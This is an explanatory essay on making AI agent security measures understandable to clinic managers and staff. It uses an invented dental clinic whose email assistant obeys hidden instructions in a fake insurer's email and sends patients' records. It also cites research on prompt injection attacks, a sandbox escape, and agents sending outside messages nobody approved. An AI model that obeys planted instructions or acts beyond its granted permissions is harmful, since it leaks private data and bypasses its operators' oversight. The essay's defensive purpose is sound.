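# Making AI security measures understandable to non-specialist users and operators

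## The protections around an AI assistant and the people who rely on them

AI security measures are the techniques and settings that keep an AI system from causing harm when someone tries to misuse or mislead it. A chatbot that only answers questions usually causes harm by giving a bad answer. Many assistants now also read email, browse websites, fill in forms and send messages in their owner's name. An AI system that acts through tools in this way is called an agent, and the people who run agents often have no training in security. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, according to which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. These users choose the settings and answer the prompts, so security depends partly on whether they understand what each protection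 does.

### One email in a dental clinic

Suppose a dental clinic uses an AI assistant that reads its inbox, searches the web and sends email. The practice manager connected the accounts and chose what the assistant may do without asking. She is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up an AI system for others. The receptionist, who gives the assistant its daily tasks, is the user.

On Monday morning the receptionist asks the assistant to go through the weekend's email and deal with anything routine. One message looks like a billing query from a dental insurer, but further down it contains instructions for any software reading it to reply with the records of last month's patients attached. The receptionist might not see these instructions even if he opened the message, because an attacker can write them in white text on a white background (Microsoft, 2025). The assistant finds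 the patients' forms and X-rays in the inbox and sends them. The receptionist gets a summary that lists the message as a completed billing query. Nobody stole a password, and the assistant used only the access the manager had given it.

This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text the AI reads contains instructions that it follows against the user's interest. The clinic is invented, but the pattern is well documented. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a subtler email, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It was disguised as a colleague's follow-up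 on a restructuring and told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

Researchers carried out those attacks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) still reported no significant use of the technique by real attackers. That has begun to change. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions, designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant.

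### Why the assistant follows the email

The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text as one long sequence and predicts what comes next. The manager's settings, the receptionist's request and the insurer's email all enter the same sequence. As a result, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025, there are no instructions and no data inside the model, only the next token (a word or a piece of one).

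He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor typed commands into a web form and the database ran them. Developers solved that problem by setting the command's structure before inserting the visitor's text, so the database could never read the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same solution does not work for language models. Ordinary language lacks the grammar that separates commands from content in a database language, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

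Developers label each stretch of text by its origin, so an email reaches the model marked as outside material. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such labels are useful practice but create no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined several models to find out why. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words never changed, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. When they then tested text whose style and label disagreed, the classifier's reading followed the style. A passage that sounded like a user's request registered as one, even when it was labeled as outside material. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed.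 Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The clinic's assistant can therefore mistake an email written in the receptionist's style for the receptionist's own instructions.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in current architectures, where instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a division between them. The result does not rule out using software outside the model to block an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that general safeguards are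 impossible with today's models, but leaves open whether someone could build an immune one.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that even a clean separation would not be enough. Suppose a specialist's practice emails the clinic that a patient has agreed to the transfer of her X-rays. Nothing in the email is hidden. Sending the X-rays is ordinary work if the claim is true and a breach if it is false. An assistant that cannot check the claim sees the same words in both cases, so it must be equally likely to send the X-rays in both. Any setting that makes it refuse fraudulent requests more often also makes it refuse honest ones more often. A phone call to the patient would settle the matter, and they acknowledge that how often an agent faces such indistinguishable cases depends on what it can verify.

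In December 2025 OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. That admission carries some weight because OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers. Since a full solution is unlikely, the practical aim is to make attacks rarer and to limit what a successful one can do.

### The layers of protection

Companies therefore put several protections around the model. Microsoft divides them into deterministic and probabilistic protections, or more plainly, rule-based and statistical ones. A rule-based protection always blocks a defined kind of action, whatever the model outputs, while a statistical one stops attacks only some of the time. If the clinic's email system can send only to addresses on a fixed list, it won't send to the attacker's address, even after the malicious email has manipulated the model. A filter that catches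 most malicious emails may still miss the next one. Other protections work only if a person does something.

The innermost layer is training, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. OpenAI built an automated attacker that learns by trial and error which planted messages succeed, and then trains its agent against them. With such training, the clinic's assistant would often ignore the insurer's hidden lines or flag them to the receptionist. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. But training on familiar attacks may not help a model resist unfamiliar ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist injection. It sent nothing when given injections from an earlier public contest. They then gave it businesslike emails that falsely claimed it had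 permission to reply automatically. The user had asked only for a summary, but the model replied to 88% of the emails, compared with 54% for the same model without the special training.

Classifiers, separate models that scan for trouble, are also statistical. One kind reads incoming text, and in the clinic it might quarantine the insurer's email before the assistant opened it. It does best with crude attacks. OpenAI points out that when the email reads like normal office correspondence, spotting it becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that two widely available classifiers were close to guessing when they had to tell emails with a false claim of authority from otherwise identical harmless ones. Another kind of classifier looks at what the agent is about to do. It has more to go on, because sending a month of patient files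 to a stranger is suspicious however polite the email was. Some products let a model of this sort, called an automated reviewer, decide in place of the user whether an action may go ahead.

A sandbox is a rule-based protection that lets the agent run programs in an isolated environment, without reaching the rest of the computer. If the insurer's email had carried a disguised program, the sandbox would have kept that program away from the clinic's appointment system. It would not have stopped the assistant from forwarding the records, because sending email is part of the assistant's job and happens outside the sandbox. Rule-based protections can also fail when the software that enforces them has a flaw. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes how researchers escaped a sandbox in ChatGPT and thereby got around Lockdown Mode, an optional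 setting that restricts outside connections. OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

Limits on tools and network access are also rule-based, and they are the most relevant to the clinic's problem. The manager could leave the patient records unconnected, or allow email only to addresses on a list. David C recommends a principle from an online exchange between two developers that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, this would let an assistant summarise a stranger's email but not open patient files or send anything while reading it. The attack would then fail even if the model followed the email's instructions. These limits can be inconvenient. If a patient moves to another town and wants her records sent to a dentist who is not on the list, the receptionist has to send them by hand. The list also restricts only the address, so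 an attacker who has taken over a listed dentist's mailbox could still receive the records.

Approval requests depend on a person. Before the email leaves, the assistant shows the receptionist the recipient and the attachments and waits for him to allow or deny it. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before they send email or complete a purchase. In Microsoft's Outlook, the assistant can draft a message, but the user has to send it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls this check the last line of defence. Software can guarantee that the request appears, but the quality of the decision depends on what the request shows and how many the receptionist has already clicked through that day.

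The last protection, monitoring, depends on both statistical software that flags odd behaviour and people who act on its alerts. David C advises organisations to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. If an attempt on the clinic were blocked on Friday, the manager could switch off email sending before Monday. A large company has staff to do this monitoring, but a dental practice mostly relies on the vendor's monitors. A warning can also come too late. TechRadar reports that researchers got an agent called Manus to run code from an email, and that Manus warned the owner only afterwards. Such a warning would help the clinic's manager inform her patients, but it would not bring the records back.

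### What the manager decides and what the receptionist decides

Most of these layers come from the vendor, and neither person in the clinic can change how the model was trained. They make fewer decisions, but these matter a good deal. The manager decides which accounts to connect, and therefore what could be lost. She also chooses whether the assistant browses the web logged in or logged out, and whether it asks before every email or only before some. In larger workspaces, according to OpenAI, the organisation also controls which features its staff may use.

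The receptionist decides what to ask for and what to approve. OpenAI warns users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. But a busy receptionist would naturally type something similar. He may also have to watch the agent on sensitive websites, where OpenAI's Watch Mode pauses it when the user leaves the tab. A person who installs an assistant at home makes both sets of decisions, usually without noticing that they are separate.

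The manager can also write instructions for the assistant in plain words, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how much that helps. They built 100 email threads, none involving an attacker, that combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a message to an outsider that nobody had approved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, its successor GPT-5.4 in 34%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions added that external communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending the message entirely, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

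Adding one instruction is an easy way to get an improvement of that size, and the manager should do it. But the instruction works only if the model follows it, and the model processes it the same way as all the other text in the sequence. When the manager types "Never email anyone outside the clinic without asking" into an instruction box, it is a statistical protection, even though it sounds like a rule. The same words beside a switch that controls the email tool itself may describe a rule-based protection, and the two can look much alike on her screen.

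## What it means for a security measure to be legible

A security measure is legible when people can tell from what they see in front of them what it stops, what it does not stop, and what they must still do. For example, a measure is not legible to a manager who sees the same sentence in an instruction box and beside a switch, but cannot tell from her screen that only the switch always works. People do not need to know how a measure works inside to understand these three things, and an engineer who does know may still miss a step if nobody has told him it was his.

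### Two of the clinic's protections

The list of approved addresses is easy to describe, and the following description would fit on a card beside the receptionist's keyboard. The list stops email to anyone who is not on it. It doesn't check what an email contains or who is reading a listed mailbox, and it has no effect on what the assistant types into a website. The manager has to keep the list short and current, and the receptionist has to send other records by hand.

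A filter on incoming email is harder to describe. *PromptArmor* (2025) presents one in which a language model checks each text before the agent processes it and removes any planted instructions it detects. In the clinic, the insurer's email would reach the assistant without its hidden lines. But the protection is statistical, and nobody can predict which emails the filter will miss, so the receptionist still has to check the recipient and the attachments before he lets a message go out. He can't answer any of the three questions from a settings page that reads "Email protection: on", and the page would look the same if the filter were much weaker.

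No description of a security measure can list everything the measure fails to stop. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require anticipating every possible threat. The paper also warns that a narrow focus on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole. The clinic's address list can have this effect because it does its own job so reliably. A useful description states what the measure checks ("the address and nothing else"), so that readers can work out cases the writer never thought of.

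### Transparency, explainability, usability and trust

The term "legibility" was used earlier in research on personal data. In *Human-Data Interaction*, Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014) argued that making data processing transparent is not enough, because the processes are often technical and people cannot work out what they imply. They wrote that the processes should be legible, or "able to be understood by the people they concern". *Human-Data Interaction Framework* (2024) extends the idea to the security measures that protect data, but it treats legibility as a matter of transparency and explainability, and a protection can have either of these without being legible.

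Transparency means that the information is available. Mortier and colleagues mention the European rule that websites must tell visitors about cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. They consider it relatively easy to make people aware of data collection in this way, but much harder to help them understand the data and their implications. Similarly, a vendor could publish forty pages on the clinic's email filter, with test results and source code, and the manager could read them all without learning whether she still has to check outgoing attachments. The forty pages would still be useful, since someone with more training could use them to write the card for the keyboard.

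Explainability concerns the reasons for a model's output. Suppose a receptionist asks an AI assistant why it emailed patients' records to an insurer, and it answers that the insurer needed them to settle a billing query. Even if that is why the assistant sent them, the answer explains only one decision. The receptionist still doesn't know whether a filter scanned the email or whether anything would stop the next one.

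Usability is ease of operation. The filter may be the most usable protection in the clinic because it runs without anyone touching it, but for the same reason the receptionist may not know it exists. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Spero and Biddle (2020) discuss users' weak understanding of security alongside an old and influential idea in interface design, that software need not show users its internal workings. This idea serves people well in most software, since nobody needs to know how a word processor stores a paragraph, but hiding how a protection works can also hide its limits.

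Trust is willingness to rely on something. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of whether people notice attacks on the agents they use, found that users assume an agent that performs well is also safe. One teacher had believed that AI needed double or triple checking but decided that this agent "was just fine". Good performance on ordinary work is poor evidence of how an agent will handle a malicious email. Some participants also felt safer because they saw a security warning. Making a protection more legible may well reduce trust in it, and sometimes it should. For example, a receptionist who learns that the filter misses some emails has good reason to rely on it less.

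### Matching the mechanism to the user's goals

Saltzer and Schroeder came close to the idea of legibility in their eight design principles for protecting information, one of which was that the design should not be secret. The last principle, psychological acceptability, is that the interface should be so easy to use that people routinely apply the protections correctly. The user's "mental image of his protection goals" should also match the mechanisms he must use, because he will make errors if he has to translate his needs into a radically different language.

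The paper starts from what the user wants to protect, rather than from how accurately the user understands the mechanism. Better explanations might improve that understanding, but the designer may also have to change the mechanism or its controls.

Suppose the manager wants patient records to go only to the dentists she refers patients to. A settings page that lists those dentists by name, with a box to tick beside each, matches her goal closely. If the page instead asks for permitted domains, the part of an email address after the @ sign, she has to translate her goal into domains and can make a mistake even though she knows what she wants. For example, if one of the dentists uses Gmail, she might enter gmail.com, which would let the assistant send records to anyone with a Gmail account.

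An instruction box lets her type her goal in her own words, but it leaves the translation to the model, and she cannot inspect the result. If she had entered gmail.com on the settings page, a colleague could at least have spotted it there. Even if the instruction matches her goal word for word, she cannot tell from that how far she can rely on the mechanism.

### The browser padlock

For years browsers displayed a small padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between the browser and the site. The padlock meant only that outsiders could not read or alter that traffic, so a fake bank site built to steal passwords could have one too.

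*It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), a study by Google researchers, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States about what the padlock meant. Respondents chose from a list and could tick several answers. While 70% correctly ticked that the connection is secure, 74% ticked "the website is secure", and 51% thought the padlock meant that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected connection security alone. Another 59% expected it along with other protections, and the remaining 30% expected only other protections, such as a defence against phishing (fake messages and sites that trick people into giving up passwords).

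The 59% knew what the padlock stopped but believed it also stopped things it did not. They had just seen a browser panel that described the connection as secure. Telling people accurately what a protection covers apparently does not keep them from expecting more.

Google cited the survey when it announced that Chrome would drop the padlock. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 11% of participants "correctly understood the precise meaning" of the icon. That figure reflects a strict standard, since most of the other 89% knew part of the answer. Google said the misunderstanding was harmful because nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and therefore displayed the padlock too. The icon had also stopped distinguishing sites. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, but by 2023 more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used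 it.

Google had redesigned the padlock in 2016 because users misunderstood it, but the misunderstanding persisted. It planned to replace the padlock in September 2023 with the "tune" icon, which people commonly associate with settings. The company expected the new icon to look more clickable and not suggest that a site was trustworthy. Chrome would continue to warn users about unencrypted connections.

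Removing a familiar symbol can also discourage people from using a legitimate site. When the padlock was in view, 74% of the survey's respondents said they would probably continue with their order from a legitimate shop, compared with 53% with the tune icon and 50% with no icon. Among respondents who had noticed that the padlock was missing, only about a fifth would continue, but this rose to 78% once they saw the panel with security details. The panel reassured them without necessarily informing them. Desktop users most often picked the site's certificate as helpful information, but their comments suggested that they did not understand what a certificate was.

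A shield labelled "Protected" beside the clinic's inbox could mislead in the same way, and the consequences might be worse. Encryption worked the same way on every page that displayed the padlock. The shield would encourage the receptionist to expect too much of a statistical filter that sometimes fails even at its own task.

### How to measure legibility

Comprehension questions are the simplest measure, but the result depends heavily on how researchers score them. When the Google team tested the padlock, 70% of people ticked the right answer, but the team put comprehension at 11% because it also counted wrong answers against people. A questionnaire about the clinic's address list should therefore include plausible false statements, such as "The list stops the assistant from sending the wrong patient's file."

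People can repeat a description correctly and still misapply it. A tester can check for this by describing several situations and asking them which ones the protection will block. This works well for rule-based protections, because each situation has a definite answer. For a statistical filter, it makes more sense to ask how many of twenty malicious emails would get through.

Neither method captures what people do when they are busy. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that people may never think about the padlock while they are browsing. They cite an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues, in which every participant in a simulated online banking task entered a password even though the padlock had disappeared. Von Zezschwitz's respondents had described themselves as far more cautious. The paper's other evidence includes a study by Ma and colleagues, who found that more participants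 clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when signs of HTTPS were present.

Watching people during a simulated attack gives the most realistic evidence, but the results depend on more than legibility. *Are You Sure?* found that users became so absorbed in their main task that they had no attention left for security. The users who resisted attacks stood out for their habitual scepticism, which the study distinguishes from technical knowledge. The receptionist might miss an attack because the phone rang, despite understanding the address list perfectly, and a suspicious colleague might catch it without understanding the list. Testers therefore also need to ask comprehension questions to find out why someone failed.

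Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. That match was poor in a Cardiff Metropolitan University survey by Carroll and her colleagues. According to Deccan Herald's *The vast majority of us have no idea what the padlock icon*, 63% of the 463 people who answered a question about the padlock said they knew, or thought they knew, what it meant, but only about 7% got it right.

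The Brier score puts a number on this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In the version now common for yes-or-no events, it is the mean of the squared differences between stated confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Here N is the number of answers, confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier's original formula added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large.) Suppose the receptionist states how confident he is that the address list will block each of three actions:

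| What the assistant tries to do | Confidence that the list blocks it | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email records to an unknown address | 0.9 | 1 (blocked) | 0.01 |
| Email records to a listed dentist whose mailbox an attacker controls | 0.8 | 0 (not blocked) | 0.64 |
| Type a patient's details into a web form | 0.7 | 0 (not blocked) | 0.49 |

The squared differences add up to 1.14, so his score is 0.38. He would have done better by answering 0.5 every time, which always gives 0.25. If he then read the card beside his keyboard and changed his answers to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, his score would improve to about 0.05.

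Overstating his confidence would worsen his expected score. Suppose he is 70% sure that the list will block something, and that 70% is the correct probability. If he states 0.7, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he claims certainty, it rises to 0.30, which is worse. Brier remarked that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would fool nobody but himself.

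Three answers illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge a person or a settings page. The score also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because squaring removes the sign. The direction matters for a security measure because someone who underestimates the address list may waste time on needless checks, while someone who overestimates it may lose the patients' records. A tester should therefore report whether people were overconfident or underconfident.

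### Legible to whom, and how far

A security measure can be legible to the operator but not to the user, because they see different things. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant can email records only to approved addresses. The manager can see the list of addresses on her settings page, but when it blocks an email, the receptionist may see only "Message not sent". He cannot tell whether the cause is a rule, a fault or an attack. If he assumes a fault, he may send the records himself, bypassing the protection. It would help if the message added, "This address is not on the clinic's list. Phone the recipient before sending anything by hand."

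A user can also understand a measure better than the operator does. The receptionist may know from daily use that approval requests show only the names of attachments, while the manager who switched them on believes that they show the contents. Technical training does not rule out such mistakes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes "firewalls" to protect agents that use tools, warns that developers may over-rely on defences without fully understanding when they work. It also states that its own firewalls assume that the user's task is trustworthy and that the tools are secure, apart from the poisoned data they may return. A developer can use that statement to see what the firewalls don't cover, but the clinic's manager would need someone to explain what it means for her inbox.

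The manager and the receptionist need different answers because they have different things left to do. The manager has to know who maintains the list and what it does not cover. The receptionist mainly has to know what to do when it blocks something. Mortier and colleagues similarly do not expect every user to manage their personal data continuously.

Legibility also comes in degrees, and a single scale would hide differences in what people understand. Few people fully understood the padlock. Most understood it partly, and the gap in their understanding led to over-reliance, which means trusting a protection beyond what it does. Someone else might know a protection's limits but not realise that they had to do a remaining check themselves. A vendor that tested its settings page on fifty practice managers could report how many answered each of the three questions correctly. If the padlock is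 any guide, they would do worst on the question about what the protection does not stop.

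## Why the people who rely on a protection should understand it

Making a protection legible takes work. Somebody has to write the card beside the receptionist's keyboard, test it and update it when the software changes, and the receptionist has to read it. The vendor could spend the same effort on a stronger filter. The case for spending it on people's understanding rests on four claims:

1. Users and operators make choices that change how secure the system is.
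2. They choose better when they have a correct picture of its protections.
3. Many of them lack that picture.
4. Someone can give it to them at a cost worth paying.

The argument works only if all four are true. A separate argument, from consent and accountability, would hold even if understanding prevented no harm.

### The choices people make

Some of the clearest evidence about users' choices comes from OpenClaw, an agent that people install and configure themselves. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that when users talked about risk, they meant which files, credentials and networks the agent could reach, and that they set this access when they installed it. One user ran the agent on a separate server to keep it away from personal files. Another complained that the default configuration gave full control of the agent to anyone who found the computer's internet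 address. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites security audits showing that agents in general often start out with exposed management ports and more privileges than usual.

The clinic's manager likewise settles what a malicious email could steal before the receptionist types a single request.

Someone who turns on human approval for an AI agent's actions may gain a lot of protection or almost none. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a test in which the agent's defences succeeded only 17% of the time without human approval, and between 19% and 92% of the time with it.

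Ordinary chatbot users make such choices too. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Of the 601 who used them at work, 23.6% had given the chatbot access to another program, most often office software, a calendar or an email client. About half of these, or 12% of the work users, had also given it material they had not created. An attack like the insurer's email needs both outside text and a connected program. The survey was done in June and July 2024, when fewer products could act on a user's behalf, so the share may well be higher now.

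Grosse and Ebert also found that the only significant predictor of who gave a chatbot access at work was whether they were allowed to use chatbots there. People's self-rated skill with technology and their concern about security did not predict it. This suggests that an operator's decision can matter more than a user's own caution.

### Whether a correct picture leads to better choices

People who lack an accurate understanding of a threat usually have their own theory of it. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight such theories, or folk models, among home computer users, four about viruses and other malicious software and four about hackers. People used these models to decide which security software to install and which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring advice. For example, someone who believes that hackers target only the rich has a logical reason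 to leave a cheap laptop unprotected. Wash argued that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in these models, since owners do not take steps against a threat their model leaves out.

A folk model based on computer viruses could mislead the clinic's receptionist in the same way. A prompt injection can work when the assistant reads an email, without anyone opening anything. But if the receptionist believes that an email can do harm only when someone opens an attachment, he will see no danger in asking the assistant to read his messages.

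Folk models of AI products can also contradict each other. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people about the controls on chatbots. One participant wondered how secure their information could be without a login. Another liked optional login because having no account meant less exposure. Making login optional made people feel significantly less protected overall, which the paper attributes to these conflicting models. These two participants would probably choose opposite settings, each for a sensible reason, and a clearer setting would not help them unless they also learned what an account does to their data.

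All of this is good evidence that beliefs guide choices, but weaker evidence that correcting a belief improves the choice, because people can hold an accurate belief and fail to use it. *Are You Sure?* attributes people's failure to notice attacks on their agents to flawed mental models rather than carelessness, yet domain experts in the study were more susceptible than others. Expertise in a subject apparently does not give people a correct picture of the agent. Wash and Rader's *Too Much Knowledge?* surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users and found that security beliefs differed between demographic groups, so an explanation that corrects one reader's mistake may not correct another's.

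The claim is most plausible for decisions that people make without hurry. When the manager sets up the assistant, she has time to think about what each connection allows, and a mistaken idea of how it works will do lasting damage. A receptionist with a patient at the desk may act without thinking about how it works.

### What people believe protects them

Some people rely on protections that do not exist. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support. Participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, protected these conversations as it would a session with a licensed therapist. They also took the chatbot's human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability. Twenty-one interviews can't show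 how common the mistake is. Clinic staff could easily make it too, because they know that privacy law covers patient records and may assume that it still applies when they paste those records into any chatbot.

Others do not know about protections that do exist. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 53.8% of regular users did not know that a company could use their data to improve its models, and another 10.5% believed that it did not. Asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% were unsure and only 14.1% knew that they could. Even people who find the control may misunderstand it. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used the privacy controls that chatbots offered, and many had wrong expectations about what opting out or deleting data would do. People are unlikely to understand defences against prompt injection any better, since these privacy settings at least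 have names made of ordinary words.

People who use AI agents also have trouble telling what they still need to do themselves. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using commercial agents and found that they were confused about what the agents did, why, and what users were supposed to do. When participants tried to make slides with an agent called Operator, it repeatedly asked them to take over and sign in, which they had not expected and did not want.

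Software professionals may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who work with agents and then surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One admitted to understanding only the output and "observable things". The difference may come from the method, since a questionnaire lets people rate their understanding without explaining it. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with each other, because 62.6% of respondents doubted that agents always did what they claimed to be doing. At least a third of the sample must therefore have claimed full understanding while having such doubts.

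Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. The clinic's assistant has access to both. Programmers can refuse more easily because an agent that writes code rarely needs email, but the manager might still want to know that most respondents would not accept her configuration.

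There is less evidence about people in the manager's position. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that more than 70% had concerns about the security and privacy of AI systems and more than half thought there was too little guidance on using them. According to Alston Privacy, a blog on privacy law, about a third of the firms in a government survey of British businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Only 24% of these had any practices for managing the security risks, and a third of businesses had no plans to introduce any. These figures give little reason to assume that a manager understands her settings, though she may do so even in a firm without written practices. None of these studies asked the people who configure assistants for small organisations what they think would stop a malicious email.

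### Herley's case for ignoring advice

People may not understand how a protection works and still be right not to want to learn. Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about passwords, phishing and browser warnings in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Herley thought users who ignore security advice were making a rational trade, though experts often call them lazy. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, usually every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

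His test compares the two. Suppose that a piece of advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and that a victim suffers harm H. Following the advice is worthwhile only if

cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. The average loss per user is 1% of 10 hours, which is six minutes (360 seconds) a year, or just under one second a day. So even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste more time than it saved if following it took each user more than a second a day. If it stopped only half of the attacks, the limit would be half a second.

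The advice was even harder to justify with real figures. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was about 2.2 minutes per user per year. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate error, the browser's warning that it cannot verify a site's identity, had ever saved a user from harm. Since US banks usually refunded stolen money, customers often had little to gain from being careful.

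Herley still supported giving some security advice, but he recommended that experts aim it at the people most at risk, drop what is out of date and rank the rest by importance. He also pointed out that nobody knew how often most attacks succeeded, and without that number no one can tell whether a piece of advice passes his test.

### The same sum for the clinic

An assistant with access to patient records changes the quantities in Herley's test. Using assumed numbers for a clinic, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker gets records out through the assistant, and that a successful attack exposes the files of 400 patients. Each patient loses two hours dealing with the consequences, and the staff lose 200 hours tracing the leak, notifying people and answering the phone, for a total of 1,000 hours. Suppose also that the manager and the receptionist halve the risk when they understand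 the protections and act accordingly.

| | Herley's example | The clinic (assumed figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack per year | 1% per user | 1% for the clinic |
| Time lost in a successful attack | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Share of the risk removed | All | Half |
| Time worth spending per year | 6 minutes per user | 5 hours for the clinic |
| Time worth spending per day | Just under 1 second | 72 seconds (250 working days) |

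Five hours a year is enough to do something useful. If the manager spends an hour learning what her settings allow and the receptionist spends half an hour on the card and its updates, three and a half hours remain, or about 50 seconds per working day. In that time the receptionist could check the recipient and attachments of five outgoing emails, at ten seconds each. He would not have time to search every incoming message for hidden instructions, and advice to do so would fail Herley's test in the clinic as well.

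The result depends heavily on the chance of an attack. At 0.1% a year, the saving falls to half an hour, and even the manager's one hour of learning takes more time than it saves. Real attacks on assistants have only begun to appear, so nobody can estimate this rate with much confidence.

It also depends on whose time counts. Of the 1,000 hours, 800 belong to the patients. If the manager considers only her staff's 200 hours, the expected saving is one hour a year, less than the hour and a half that she and the receptionist would spend learning, so from a purely selfish point of view she would be right not to bother. But unlike Herley's users, who mostly decided about their own risk, she is deciding for hundreds of people who can't see her settings. Counting hours also leaves out harms that take no time. Dental forms often ask about conditions such as HIV, and a patient whose answer leaks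 has lost much more than two hours.

So this calculation supports giving a short explanation to the few people whose choices affect many others, but not long training to everyone who uses an assistant.

### Why passengers need not understand brakes

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still think the clinic's staff are the wrong people to educate. Car passengers trust their lives to the brakes, though few could explain how brakes work. Engineers design the brakes to work every time, and inspectors check them. An AI vendor could likewise ship its assistant with safe default settings and have experts certify it. The staff would then have no security choices to make, so it would hardly matter whether they could make good ones.

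Much of this objection is right. The clinic already relies on others for the model's training, the classifiers and the sandbox. A safer default would have helped OpenClaw's owners more than a lesson about internet addresses. Small firms often leave security to specialists: in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. Software may even be better at blocking an agent's overreach than the rules people write. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and the policies they had written blocked less overreach than an automated reviewer did.

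But a brake has one purpose, and everyone in the car agrees on it. Emailing X-rays can be ordinary work or a breach, as with the specialist's transfer request. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied could find the same type of permission acceptable or unacceptable, depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Of these practitioners, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

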